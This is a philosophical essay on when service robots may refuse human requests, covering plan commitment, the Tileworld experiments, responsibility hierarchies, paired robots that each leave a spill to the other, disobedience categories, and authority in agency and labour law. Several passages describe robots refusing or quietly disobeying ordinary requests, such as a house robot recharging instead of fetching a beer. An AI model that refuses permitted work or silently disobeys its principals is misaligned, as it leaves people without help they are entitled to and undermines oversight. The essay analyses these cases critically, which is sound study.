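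Bratman judges a habit of not reconsidering plans by its results over time, so the habit can be rational even though it sometimes leads a person to stick with a plan that a moment's thought would have improved. By the same reasoning, a well-designed robot will sometimes refuse a request it ought to have accepted. The habit's long-run benefits are little comfort to that requester, but other people and machines also benefit because they can rely on a robot that keeps to its plans. If a cleaning robot dropped its noon round whenever a passer-by wanted something, nobody could count on it to clean at noon.

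### What it takes to keep a commitment

Cohen and Levesque tried to state exactly what their household robot Willie lacked when it dropped the beer for something else. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), they define a persistent goal:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here x is the agent and p is the state of affairs it wants, such as the owner having a beer. Under the formula, the agent has the goal that p will be true later, believes that p is not true yet, and keeps the goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be (□¬p). Willie gave up on bringing the beer while believing neither, so it never had a persistent goal of bringing one.

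Their story continues with two less well-known versions of Willie. The manufacturer repairs the robot and sends it back. The owner asks for a beer, hears which brand it is, and says never mind. Willie brings it anyway. After another repair, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie fetches it, smashes the bottle in front of the owner and leaves. Willie later explains that a commitment ends once it is impossible to fulfil, and that smashing the bottle had made this one impossible.

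The Willie that brings the unwanted beer follows the definition exactly, because when the owner says never mind, the beer has not been delivered and delivering it is still possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore let a persistent goal depend on a further condition, such as the owner still wanting the beer. The agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that the condition no longer holds.

Another part of their theory rules out smashing the last bottle as a way to escape the goal of bringing the beer. An agent's goals must be consistent with each other and with its beliefs. Willie believes that smashing the last bottle would leave no beer, so it cannot choose to smash it while it still has the goal of bringing the beer. It would have to drop that goal first, while bringing the beer was still possible, and the definition forbids this.

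Whether a robot can interrupt its work for a new request depends on the condition attached to its goal. If a robot cleaning a corridor may stop only when the corridor is clean or impossible to clean, it cannot stop for anyone, however urgent the need. If it may stop whenever something better comes up, it behaves like the first Willie. A usable condition has to specify the kinds of event that release the robot from its goal, much as a designer has to choose the triggers that override Bratman's filter.

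The definition also sets no deadline, so a persistent goal does much less to prevent a robot from delaying a task than from forgetting it. Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent doesn't put off a goal forever, but a robot that runs errands for a week before cleaning the corridor still has the persistent goal of cleaning it during that week.

### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question, which Kinny and Georgeff (1991) investigated in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They ran experiments in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette had designed for testing agents in a changing environment. The agent only has to reach holes, instead of pushing tiles into them as in the original. The holes appear at random, vary in point value, and vanish after a while.

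The agent picks a hole, plans a route and sets off. Planning takes time, and the world keeps changing meanwhile. Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that differed in how much of a plan they carried out before reconsidering it. A "bold" agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step. They also varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and measured an agent's effectiveness as the points it earned divided by the points available.

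All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster, but their ranking depended on how fast it changed. The bold agent did better in a slowly changing world, because it spent its time reaching holes while the cautious agent kept stopping to check a plan that was nearly always still good. When the world changed rapidly, the bold agent kept walking towards holes that no longer existed, and the cautious agent did better because it noticed when its target had vanished or a more attractive hole had opened nearby. The longer each plan takes to make, the more a cautious agent loses by replanning.

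Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans unless particular events occurred, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. Reacting to that event made a bold agent more effective. This is probably the most useful result for a robot that takes requests. An ideal agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its mind, but it cannot know in advance when that is. Instead, a robot can reconsider when it detects an event from a short list of those that usually make a plan worthless, which takes little computation.

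These results suggest that a robot that cleans an empty office at night should be fairly bold, and one that works in an emergency department should be fairly cautious. A robot that moves between the two may need both settings. Planning may also take a modern robot only a tiny fraction of the time it needs to cross a room, and where it does, the time spent reconsidering is a weak reason for not considering a request.

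However, the experiments are limited evidence about refusing requests, because nobody in the Tileworld asks the agent for anything. An agent that misses a hole loses points, while a person whose request a robot ignores may be annoyed or may slip on a wet floor. Also, a cautious agent is one that checks its plan often, and it could still refuse nearly every request after checking.

### The hierarchy behind "not my job"

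The cleaning robot in the spill example cites another robot's schedule rather than a task of its own. Slavkovik and colleagues take the example from Michael Fisher's 2025 workshop paper, *From Responsibility, via Indifference, to Recklessness*, and explain it with two hierarchies of responsibilities. The first ranks agents by how responsible they are for an activity, so for this floor the scheduled robot ranks above one that happens to be passing. The second ranks the things a single agent is responsible for. The agent may also be responsible to others, such as a ward manager or a fellow robot.

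They derive two permissions to refuse from these hierarchies. An agent may refuse a request it considers less important than at least one of its other responsibilities. It may also refuse a request it could carry out if it believes another agent is capable of the task and more responsible for it.

Taken literally, the permission to refuse less important requests is too broad, because almost any robot has some responsibility more important than fetching a chair. A robot that must raise the alarm in a fire could refuse every request for a chair, even when there is no fire. The more important responsibility justifies a refusal only if the robot must spend time on it now, or will have to before it could finish the requested task.

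Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Forward Responsibility in Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, work out in more detail how a robot might use such a ranking. A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it wants to achieve and what it is committed to doing, a design that owes much to Bratman. They add responsibilities, each of which is a bundle of goals on one topic. Their domestic robot has three:

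| Responsibility | Goals | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Lock the front door; search for trip hazards | 2 |
| Cleaning | Clean the bathroom; clean the bedroom | 1 |
| Cooking | Cook breakfast; make a grocery list | 1 |

When the robot chooses what to do next, it prefers work at a higher level. Cardoso and colleagues warn that this can lead to starvation, the computing term for a task never running because more important tasks always come first. For example, a robot that can always search for one more trip hazard will never clean the bathroom. Operating systems often prevent this by raising a task's priority the longer it waits, and a robot could do the same for postponed requests. Cardoso and colleagues had defined the rules formally but had not yet implemented them in an agent programming language.

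The example also shows that a robot's decision to refuse depends heavily on how it classifies the request. A puddle on the floor is dirt, so removing it counts as cleaning, which is level 1. But someone could slip on the puddle, which arguably makes it a hazard, which is level 2. A schedule that assigns the floor to another robot at noon was presumably made for ordinary dust, by someone who did not know about the spill. The refusing robot therefore applies a sensible ranking to a case that the ranking may not have been designed for.

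### When every robot leaves the job to another

Slavkovik and colleagues write that the more responsible agent "will/should tackle this". The slash joins two different claims. That another robot should clean the floor follows from the schedule. That it will do so is a prediction, and it can be false while the schedule is perfectly clear. Here is how the rule can fail with two robots, A and B:

1. At ten o'clock, a visitor asks A to clean up a spill. A's schedule assigns that floor to B at noon. A believes that B is capable and more responsible, so it refuses.
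2. A manager has changed the schedule since A last received a copy. B has the new version, which assigns the floor to A. When a nurse asks B to clean up the spill, B applies the same rule and refuses.
3. Each robot has refused the request, so neither adds it to its list of tasks. Noon passes, and nobody comes.
4. At one o'clock, A drives past the puddle. This doesn't correct its mistake, because a wet floor is also what A would expect to see if B were running late.

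Both robots are working properly and follow the rule correctly, but they act on a false belief, and nothing they later observe reveals the error. The outcome could be the same even with only one copy of the schedule, for example if B has broken down and A hasn't been told. Adding more robots may not help, since each would then have more of the other robots to rely on.

People make a similar mistake. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four others could hear it too. People in that position may also fear embarrassment. Robots don't, but the rule alone is enough to stop them from acting.

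It is also unclear whom to blame afterwards. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which a group is responsible but the responsibility of its individual members may be unclear. On one common definition, an individual is responsible for an outcome it could have prevented. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) objects that in group decisions this definition often leaves no one responsible. The puddle poses a different difficulty because either robot could have cleaned it up, so the definition makes both responsible.

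The puddle produces a gap only if each robot's reliance on the other counts as an excuse. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) defines a form of responsibility that an agent avoids if it has an excuse for its choice of strategy, and uses the example of Anna, a robot with several cleaning jobs in a shopping centre. A robot that left a puddle because it was busy with a more important job might well have a good excuse, but assuming that B would clean it up is a poor excuse for A when A could have asked B by radio in under a second.

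In a confirmed handover, A asks B to take the request and remains responsible for it until B replies that it has accepted. If B declines, as it would in the example, A learns that one of the schedules is wrong. If B has broken down, no reply comes and A keeps the job. If B accepts but its reply gets lost, both robots go to clean the puddle, which wastes a few minutes but is much better than neither going. Baldoni and colleagues (2019) give a related reason for an agent to report a problem to one equipped to handle it, which is that the agent that detects the problem may not be.

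Even after B confirms that it will take the job, it may abandon it, as Willie did with the beer, or run out of battery on the way. A can guard against this with a time limit. A notes that B has promised to finish by noon, checks the floor shortly afterwards, and cleans it or alerts a person if it is still wet. Each robot should pass the time limit on with the request. Otherwise the job could go from A to B, to a third robot and back to A, and the floor would still be wet even though every handover was confirmed.

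Cardoso and colleagues propose a system in which robots share a responsibility and broadcast a message whenever one of them adopts or drops it. Once the recommended number of robots has adopted it, any further robot that tries to adopt it becomes a backup and keeps the responsibility at an idle level. In this system, robots change the priority they give to a shared responsibility when too few or too many others are engaged with it. A backup can therefore step in when another robot broadcasts that it is dropping the responsibility. But a robot whose battery dies in a lift sends no message, so the system would also need a time limit.

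### What an efficiency-based refusal must show

Slavkovik and colleagues require a robot that refuses a request on grounds of efficiency to give sufficient details of the hierarchies of responsibilities behind its decision. They also hold that a justification, unlike an explanation, must show why no other decision was possible. Taken literally, that standard is too strict here, because the robot could have cleaned up the spill. But it can show that cleaning up would have been a worse use of its time, given its goal-setter's priorities. To see this, the requester needs to know the competing task, its priority, and who will meet the request and when.

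A robot that refuses because of a competing task has to name a specific, current task, such as "I am cleaning the treatment room for a patient who arrives at ten," so that the requester can check the reason. "I am busy" is too vague to check. An idle robot that leaves a job to a colleague has no competing task, and it should say so instead of implying that it is busy.

The refusal itself cannot establish which job has priority. A robot that uses only a filter detects that the request conflicts with its plan but does not compare the two. If the goal-setter has given each responsibility a priority level in advance, the robot can compare the jobs by looking up their levels, without reasoning at length. It should also say how it has classified the request, since the visitor may be able to point out that the spill is a hazard at the top of the stairs and not ordinary dirt.

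If the robot says that someone else will meet the request, it should name that agent, say whether the agent has confirmed, and say when it will do the task. "Another robot is responsible for this floor" doesn't say whether that robot has confirmed or when it will come. If nobody will meet the request, the robot should say so, so that the requester can find another way to get the task done.

The robot does not need to recite its whole schedule. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, argue that disclosing everything about how a robot works makes it less transparent, because the listener can no longer tell what matters. For the spill, two sentences would be enough: "The other cleaning robot has confirmed that it will mop this floor at noon. I will check at 12:05." If the visitor knows that a group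 of patients will walk through at eleven, which the schedule does not record, they can then tell the robot that noon is too late.

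## Whether efficiency and norms are different kinds of reason

A cleaning robot that leaves a spill until noon seems to have a different kind of reason from a taxi that refuses an illegal U-turn. The robot's reason comes from its work, while the taxi's comes from a rule. The difference is hard to state exactly, partly because philosophers use "practical" and "normative" in other ways, and partly because keeping to an efficient schedule can itself be something a robot ought to do.

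### What the words mean in philosophy

For most philosophers, a practical reason is any reason for doing something, as opposed to a reason for believing something. A normative reason is one that counts in favour of an action or a belief. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, contrasts normative reasons with explanatory ones, which are facts that explain something, such as why a storm occurred. A broken microphone may explain why a robot didn't bring someone a sandwich, but it doesn't count in favour of withholding the sandwich.

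In this vocabulary, the ban on U-turns is both a practical and a normative reason, because it counts against an action. The same is true of the fact that another robot will mop the floor at noon. Slavkovik and colleagues draw a narrower contrast, between legal or ethical rules and the robot's own goals. "Norm-based" and "efficiency-based" are safer labels for it.

### Habermas's three claims

Slavkovik and colleagues mention their three grounds for refusal alongside the objective, subjective and practical grounds that Singh and Singh take from Habermas. Habermas used other names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that speakers make three "validity claims", which a listener can accept or reject. Speakers claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they are sincere. Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*,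 notes that Habermas never defined the term precisely, and said only that truth is a validity claim and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it.

Singh and Singh replace Habermas's claim to rightness with a "practical" claim. If a driverless car drives on the wrong side of the road in heavy traffic, the practical question is whether it was wise to risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one. That sounds more like a question about good judgement than about shared norms, so the meaning of "practical" had already moved somewhat away from Habermas before Slavkovik and colleagues used the word for efficiency.

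Unlike the grounds for refusal, Habermas's claims are also useful only for checking a refusal, not for sorting refusals into kinds. He thought that every utterance makes all three claims at once, and Singh and Singh likewise expect a defensible action to be valid in all three respects. Slavkovik and colleagues instead assign each refusal to one ground. Suppose the cleaning robot says, "The other robot will mop this floor at noon." A visitor could object that the other robot has broken down, that nobody should leave a wet floor outside a ward, or that the robot is making excuses. The visitor would be disputing truth, rightness and sincerity in turn, and a passenger could raise the same three kinds of objection against the taxi.

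Elsewhere in his theory, Habermas comes closer to the distinction between efficiency and norms. He contrasts instrumental action, in which agents choose the best or only means to their ends, with communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching agreement. He argued that instrumental action depends on communicative action and not the other way round. According to the encyclopedia entry, most commentators think this argument fails, though some still find the distinction useful. Critics also object that he tended to treat instrumental action as selfish. The example of a cleaning robot supports this objection, since the robot can choose the quickest route entirely for the benefit of patients.

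### Efficiency as a requirement of reason

Suppose a robot has the goal of cleaning a ward by noon and can meet it only by refusing a request for a chair. Rationality seems to require the refusal. Kant held that whoever wills an end must will the means it needs, and he called requirements of this form hypothetical imperatives. If this is a norm for every rational agent, then an efficiency-based refusal is just a norm-based refusal that relies on a very general norm.

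Philosophers mostly agree that taking suitable means to one's ends is important, but they disagree about what makes it binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as part of practical rationality on virtually any account. In *Against All Reason?* (2023), Finlay, who is sceptical about the supposed norm, traces the dispute to Hume and Kant. Hume's followers explain what people ought to do in terms of what they desire, while Kant's followers hold that there are requirements of reason that do not depend on desire.

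Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, defends a Kantian view and argues that the requirement to take the means to our ends holds only if other principles direct us to adopt certain ends. A cleaning robot therefore could not justify a refusal just by pointing out that it has a goal. Korsgaard also grounds the requirement in the agent's autonomy, which fits a robot badly, because somebody else chose its goals and it is closer to being a means to the ward manager's end.

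Raz goes further and denies that any special norm connects means with ends. Deciding to poison someone does not give a man any reason to buy poison, although buying it would serve his goal. Raz also imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. She still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, even though feeding the child is not one of her goals. In both cases, whether the person has a reason to take the means depends on whether the end is worth pursuing, not on whether the person has adopted it.

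Raz calls the underlying idea the facilitative principle. If someone has a reason for an action, and no other reason defeats it, they have a reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make the action possible, but only one. In the case of the spill, the reason for having a dry floor supports sending either robot and does not by itself favour the scheduled one. If waiting is better, it is because the plans differ in some way, such as in the work that the passing robot would have to put off.

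Even so, something seems wrong with people who never take the means to their ends. Raz describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer, but has no intention of ever making one. She seems irrational whether or not the car is a good buy. John Broome and R. Jay Wallace explain such cases with a requirement on the combination of her attitudes. Raz puts it roughly like this, where E is the end and M is a means to it:

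It ought to be the case that (if she intends E, she does M).

The brackets leave the woman two ways to comply. She can make an offer or stop intending to buy the car, so it does not follow that she ought to make an offer. Raz objects that a reason to comply is also a reason for each way of complying. The woman's intention would then give her a reason to make an offer, and the poisoner's would give him a reason to buy poison. Raz thinks the woman's fault lies in how her mind is working. She may be dithering or weak-willed, and these faults can equally affect people who are deciding which ends to adopt. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, summarises the position as the view that a tendency to take the necessary means is an admirable trait, but reason does not strictly require it.

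This conclusion is unusual because, according to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, theorists who think that reason requires coherence rarely exempt coherence between means and ends. Rippon supports a requirement like the bracketed one in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*. He argues that if people have reason to take the means only to ends they should have, it is hard to explain what is rational about someone who reasons well towards a bad end.

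The robot's refusal differs from the taxi's on either view. If the bracketed requirement holds, the robot could satisfy it by dropping its goal of finishing by noon, whereas a taxi cannot make a U-turn legal by dropping its destination. If Raz is right, there is no separate norm of efficiency, and the robot's reason is only as good as its goal. Neither view includes a rule against fetching chairs comparable to the rule against U-turns.

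Raz's view is awkward for robots that cite their goals, because a worthless goal gives a robot no reason to refuse a request. Suppose someone has accidentally set a robot to polish the same clean corridor all day. Fetching a chair would disrupt that goal, but the goal is worthless and so gives the robot no reason to refuse. Raz allows that a worthwhile goal can strengthen an agent's reason to do something. For example, running a marathon on 20 August matters more to someone trying to run one every day that month. Similarly, a worthwhile cleaning round may give a robot a stronger reason to mop a particular corridor now.

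### Duties behind a schedule

A schedule may record duties as well as goals. The ward manager may have promised a patient a treatment room at ten, and the hospital may have a legal duty to disinfect it first. If the robot stops disinfecting the room to fetch a chair, it lets down the patient, the manager and the hospital. Every efficiency-based refusal could therefore seem to be a norm-based refusal in which the robot hasn't mentioned the norm.

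Ronald Dworkin's account of duties within a community, which Singh and Singh summarise, gives this argument some support. Dworkin held that people ought to uphold norms that benefit their community if those norms are special to it, owed by one individual to another, and rooted in concern for its members, and if the community regards each member as contributing to its purpose. A rota among nurses could meet all four conditions, and a nurse who ignores it wrongs the colleague who has to cover. A robot on the same rota is a harder case, because it is doubtful whether a machine can be an equal member of a community.

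How far the argument succeeds depends on the reason for the schedule. Two robots might each refuse to fetch a chair because they have to finish a room by ten. One is disinfecting a treatment room before an operation, and the other is vacuuming an office that the manager likes to find tidy. Their schedules may look identical, but the first is based on a hygiene rule and the second only on the manager's preference. If the manager doesn't mind an untidy office this morning, the vacuuming robot has no duty to cite.

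The robot in the treatment room has both kinds of reason, but its duty works differently from a traffic rule. The duty requires a clean room by ten, and it counts against fetching a chair only because the robot does not have time for both. If another robot became free to fetch the chair, the duty would remain but would no longer conflict with the request. Extra time or extra taxis, by contrast, would not make the U-turn legal. When the schedule exists because of a duty, the robot should cite the duty. A visitor will probably accept "This room has to be disinfected before an operation" more readily than "I have a schedule."

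### The robot that recharges instead of fetching a beer

A man who has had two beers asks his house robot for another from the fridge. The robot's battery is low, so it goes to the charging station instead, and the man may be too drunk to notice. The example comes from *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Marija Slavkovik wrote with different co-authors from those on the non-compliant machines paper. In the example, "The norm is to obey the requests of the human," so the robot has broken a norm, and efficiency is only its motive.

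Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm and divide it into four types. They use "institution" to mean whoever monitors and enforces the norms.

| Type | Example | The agent's attitude | The institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | It hopes to escape notice, or expects the gain to be worth the sanction, and has no justification | Sanction the agent and review the monitoring |
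| Norm exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | It has a justification, expects no sanction, and would act the same whether or not anyone saw | Waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | They want others to see the violation, and they accept the sanction | Sanction them and record the protest as a case for reform |
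| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | It wants to be seen and sanctioned, and gives no reason | Sanction the agent and exclude it from the reform process |

They class the recharging robot as directly disobedient. They also apply the philosopher Bernard Gert's standard, which is whether impartial and reasonable agents would publicly allow a violation. They conclude that no such agent would allow this one.

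The judgement seems harsh on a robot with a low battery. It depends heavily on the robot's silence and on the chance that its owner won't notice. If the robot had said, "I have to charge for half an hour, and then I'll bring it," it would have hidden nothing and given a reason that the owner could check.

The institution's policy determines whether the more candid robot would count as an exception. In the system that Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues outline, the institution waives a sanction if the agent offers a justification that the evidence supports and the policy permits a waiver in those circumstances. Otherwise, a violation that fits no other category counts as direct disobedience. A household that accepts low batteries as a justification would therefore classify the robot differently from one that doesn't.

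They also expect a justification to show that obeying was not feasible. A robot with enough charge for one trip to the fridge could not show this. But they treat speeding by a taxi with a sick passenger as a justified exception, even though the taxi could keep to the speed limit, so they cannot mean "feasible" quite literally.

This leaves the question of whether obeying requests is a norm. The paper on non-compliant machines treats requests and norms as different things. The two papers are compatible if we distinguish a request from a rule about requests. "Bring me a beer" is not a rule, but a household may have a rule that the robot does what its owner asks. The owner's request makes that rule apply, much as a red light makes the rule about stopping apply. The same request from a passer-by does not make the rule apply. This distinction doesn't settle how much authority the owner's request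 carries.

If a household has a rule that the robot must obey its members, an efficiency-based refusal breaks that rule unless the rule allows an exception. The robot then needs a better reason than it would need to refuse a stranger. But an efficiency reason such as a low battery still isn't a norm, just as a driver's hurry isn't a norm when he breaks the speed limit. A norm-based refusal may also break the rule of obedience, but then the robot can cite another rule that conflicts with it.

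### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues also describe how an agent could decide whether to obey, using a model that they adapt from the philosopher Chris Tucker. In a comparison between options A and B, the reasons for A have two weights. The justifying weight, JW(A ∥ B), measures how strongly they support choosing A over B. The requiring weight, RW(A ∥ B), measures how strongly they count against choosing B. The model then applies two conditions:

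- A is acceptable against B if JW(A ∥ B) ≥ RW(B ∥ A).
- A is mandatory against B if RW(A ∥ B) > JW(B ∥ A).

Suppose the low battery gives recharging a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 1, while the owner's request gives fetching the beer a weight of 3 on both counts. Recharging is acceptable, because 4 is at least 3, but it is not mandatory, because 1 is less than 3. The robot may therefore do either. Now suppose the battery is full but the only beer belongs to a neighbour, and the rule against theft gives refusing a weight of 5 on both counts. Refusing is now mandatory and fetching the beer is unacceptable, because 5 is more than 3.

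The pattern in these made-up numbers, where efficiency permits a robot to refuse and norms require it to, doesn't hold in general. A hospital's goal of keeping its only delivery robot running might be important enough to make a refusal mandatory, while a minor rule of etiquette might only permit one. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues put sanctions, reputation, personal safety and public benefit into the same comparison, without separating norms from everything else.

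### Two tests

Efficiency and norms still differ after all three challenges, though less than one would expect from the labels. Either can be a reason to refuse, and a single refusal can rest on both. They differ in where the reason comes from and who can remove it. Two questions help to identify these differences, both new here rather than taken from the literature on refusing robots.

- **Change of goals.** Would the reason remain if the robot had different goals and everything else stayed the same?
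- **Waiver.** Who could remove the reason by giving permission?

The ban on U-turns applies whatever the taxi is trying to do, and neither the passenger nor the taxi company can waive it. The ward manager can remove the cleaning robot's reason for leaving the spill simply by making that floor its job for the day. The tests are more useful in three cases that are harder to classify.

### A glass of water and a cardiac arrest

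A patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. Even if the robot's only goal were to deliver drinks, the emergency would still be a reason to leave the water. Neither the thirsty patient nor the ward manager can waive that reason, though the patient in danger perhaps could, by having refused resuscitation in advance. Both tests therefore point to a norm, the duty to help someone whose life is in danger. The ethical duty is hard to deny, although legal duties to rescue vary by country.

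Slavkovik and colleagues instead call the ground objective, because there is evidence that refusing is necessary. This fits poorly with the rest of their paper. They label the example "Priority", and their discussion of task priority groups having something "more important" to do with the cleaning robot's "not my job". If the cardiac arrest is just a more important task, leaving the water is an efficiency-based refusal.

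Much of the confusion comes from the word "objective", which describes how well the facts support a refusal, not what kind of reason they support. A heart monitor can establish that a patient's heart has stopped, but that fact becomes a reason to leave the water only when combined with a duty or a goal. The fact that the U-turn is illegal is equally objective.

### Driving a taxi off-road

A passenger asks a taxi robot to go off-road, which is safe for the passenger but will damage the vehicle. Slavkovik and colleagues call the reason for refusing normative but don't name a norm. Elsewhere they suggest that a machine may need to protect itself because a damaged machine cannot protect its user or its surroundings. They also hold that a car should sacrifice itself rather than hit a pedestrian, so the norm can't be that a machine must always preserve itself. Their question "whose machine is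 this to damage?" suggests a more promising norm, based on ownership.

If a taxi refuses a request that would damage the car, its refusal is norm-based, even when the taxi company owns the car. The rule against damaging other people's property applies whatever the taxi's goals are. The refusal can look like a matter of efficiency because the company both sets the taxi's goals and can waive the rule. But the company can waive the rule only because it owns the car. If it leased the car, it could still give the taxi any destination it liked, but it couldn't permit damage to the leasing firm's property.

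If the passenger owns the car, the property rule no longer counts against the trip. The taxi can still object that a damaged car will be no use tomorrow, but this is an efficiency reason, and the owner may decide that today's trip matters more. The taxi could say "This will damage the car" whether or not the passenger owns it, but for different kinds of reason.

### A low battery

A robot with a low battery can still choose whether to comply, unlike one with an empty battery. The change-of-goals test can mislead here by making the reason to recharge look like a norm. The robot needs power whether its job is to fetch drinks, mop floors or guard a door, so the reason still applies after almost any change of goals.

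The test works if the new goal needs very little power. Suppose the owner wants one last beer before putting the robot into storage for the winter. If the robot has enough charge to reach the fridge and come back, its low battery is no reason to refuse. The reason to recharge is therefore an efficiency reason, though it serves nearly every goal a robot is likely to have.

The waiver test gives this answer more directly. The owner can say, "Bring the beer, and never mind if you run flat." But that permission would not be enough if his elderly mother lived in the house and relied on the robot to call for help when she fell. A flat battery would put her at risk, and he could not accept that risk for her. The robot would then have a norm-based reason to recharge first, and it should mention her safety as well as its battery.

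## When efficiency may outweigh a human request

How strong an efficiency reason must be to justify refusing a request depends on who is asking and how much work the request would disrupt. A robot's owner can tell it to bring a beer even if its battery runs flat, but the same instruction from a passer-by would not settle whether the robot should comply.

### How much a request weighs

A hospital visitor's wish for a chair gives a cleaning robot some reason to fetch one, which it can weigh against finishing the corridor. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that, on Raz's influential account, a command from someone with authority supplies a reason to do whatever was commanded, together with a reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against it. Raz calls this combination a preemptive reason. It replaces those considerations instead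 of being weighed with them.

The encyclopedia's example is a manager whose authority is limited to specifying what employees do at work. Her directive displaces an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient or fit better with the workplace's goals. It may not displace the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral, because that can lie outside her authority. This closely matches the distinction between a robot's practical and normative reasons for refusing. If the ward manager orders the cleaning robot to fetch a chair, her command displaces the efficiency of finishing the corridor first, but it might not displace a norm against fetching the chair.

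The manager may not know that the robot is halfway through disinfecting a treatment room. On Raz's account, the robot can tell her, because a preemptive reason rules out acting on the considerations it displaces but doesn't rule out mentioning them. If she still wants the chair, the robot should fetch it. Some philosophers think commands are ordinary reasons with unusual weight, in which case a large enough loss of efficiency could justify disobeying her. The two views will seldom lead to different behaviour when the robot can ask her.

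A passer-by's request doesn't displace a robot's other reasons for acting, however firmly the passer-by puts it. In the encyclopedia's example, a chairman proposes a time for a board meeting and takes silence as agreement. If a window washer made the same proposal, the board's silence would commit nobody. Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, holds that people obey a command when they comply because of who issued it, not because of the other merits of complying. By that standard, a robot that brings a visitor a chair because its work in the corridor can wait is helping the visitor rather than obeying.

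A passer-by may still know something the robot doesn't. Philosophers distinguish practical authorities, whose instructions are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, such as doctors, whose judgements are reasons to believe something. A visitor who says "someone nearly fell here a minute ago" has no authority to command the robot, but the robot should revise its estimate of how dangerous the puddle is.

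A robot also has more reason to fulfill a request it has already accepted, because the requester, like Willie's owner, stops looking for another way to get the job done.

It is harder to say what gives anyone authority over a robot. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. That problem is much less serious for a machine with no life of its own to lead, but the question of whose will it should serve remains. Raz's answer for people does not work well for robots. He thought that a person normally has authority over others if they would act better by following that person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. If a scheduling program became better than the ward manager at organising cleaning, this test would weaken her authority over the robot, whereas a hospital would presumably want her authority to come from her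 post.

### Agents and employees

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarizes American case law, and courts often consult it but are not bound by it. Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within the authority the principal has given, and to comply with all lawful instructions about the work from the principal or from people the principal designates.

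The section makes no exception for instructions that waste time, but it doesn't require an agent to follow instructions from strangers. An agent who spends an afternoon running errands for a passer-by may breach the section by acting outside the principal's authority. The section also mentions designated people, which suits a hospital that wants to designate nurses to direct its robots and let visitors make only small requests.

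The comparison is only an analogy, because the Restatement's definition requires the agent's consent and robots are therefore not agents in this sense. A human agent who finds the instructions foolish can also resign under section 3.10, while a robot cannot. This difference doesn't show that a robot needs more freedom to refuse, because the right to resign protects a person's freedom to work for someone else or not at all.

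Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. A cleaning schedule may stop applying in this way when a pipe bursts, and a robot that cites the schedule anyway is no longer protecting what its goal-setter wants. Section 3.16 allows several people to appoint one agent jointly, as a couple might own a house robot together. If one of them wants the floor vacuumed and the other wants a beer, the robot can't choose by working out which task is more efficient, because they disagree about what it should be doing.

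Under labour law, employees whose union contract sets up a grievance procedure must normally obey a disputed order and complain afterwards, a rule known as "obey now, grieve later" or "work now, grieve later". In *Matter of Ferreri v. New York State Thruway Auth* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the Authority's discipline of John Ferreri, an employee who had refused to return for a snow removal shift from midnight to eight in the morning.

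Ferreri had relied on two exceptions to the rule, one for orders indisputably beyond management's power and one for unusual threats to health or safety. The court decided that neither applied. The contract's overtime clause could reasonably be read as covering only how to distribute overtime, so it was not clear that management lacked the power to require it. Ferreri had not given safety as his reason when he refused, and he had offered to keep working past the end of his normal shift.

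The exception for illegal orders is narrow. In the Federal Labor Relations Authority's *VA Medical Center and AFGE Local 2386* (1990), a hospital had ordered workers in a noisy dishwashing room to wear earplugs until it could install acoustic ceiling tiles. One worker refused because nobody had discussed the order with the union or put it in writing. The arbitrator upheld his reprimand, finding that the order was at most debatably illegal and that only "flagrant and obvious illegality" would have excused him. The Authority let the award stand, citing an earlier case in which an employee was insubordinate for ignoring a dress code that the employer had introduced unlawfully.

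Neither exception covers inefficiency. An employee who thinks clearing a particular road at three in the morning is pointless still has to clear it.

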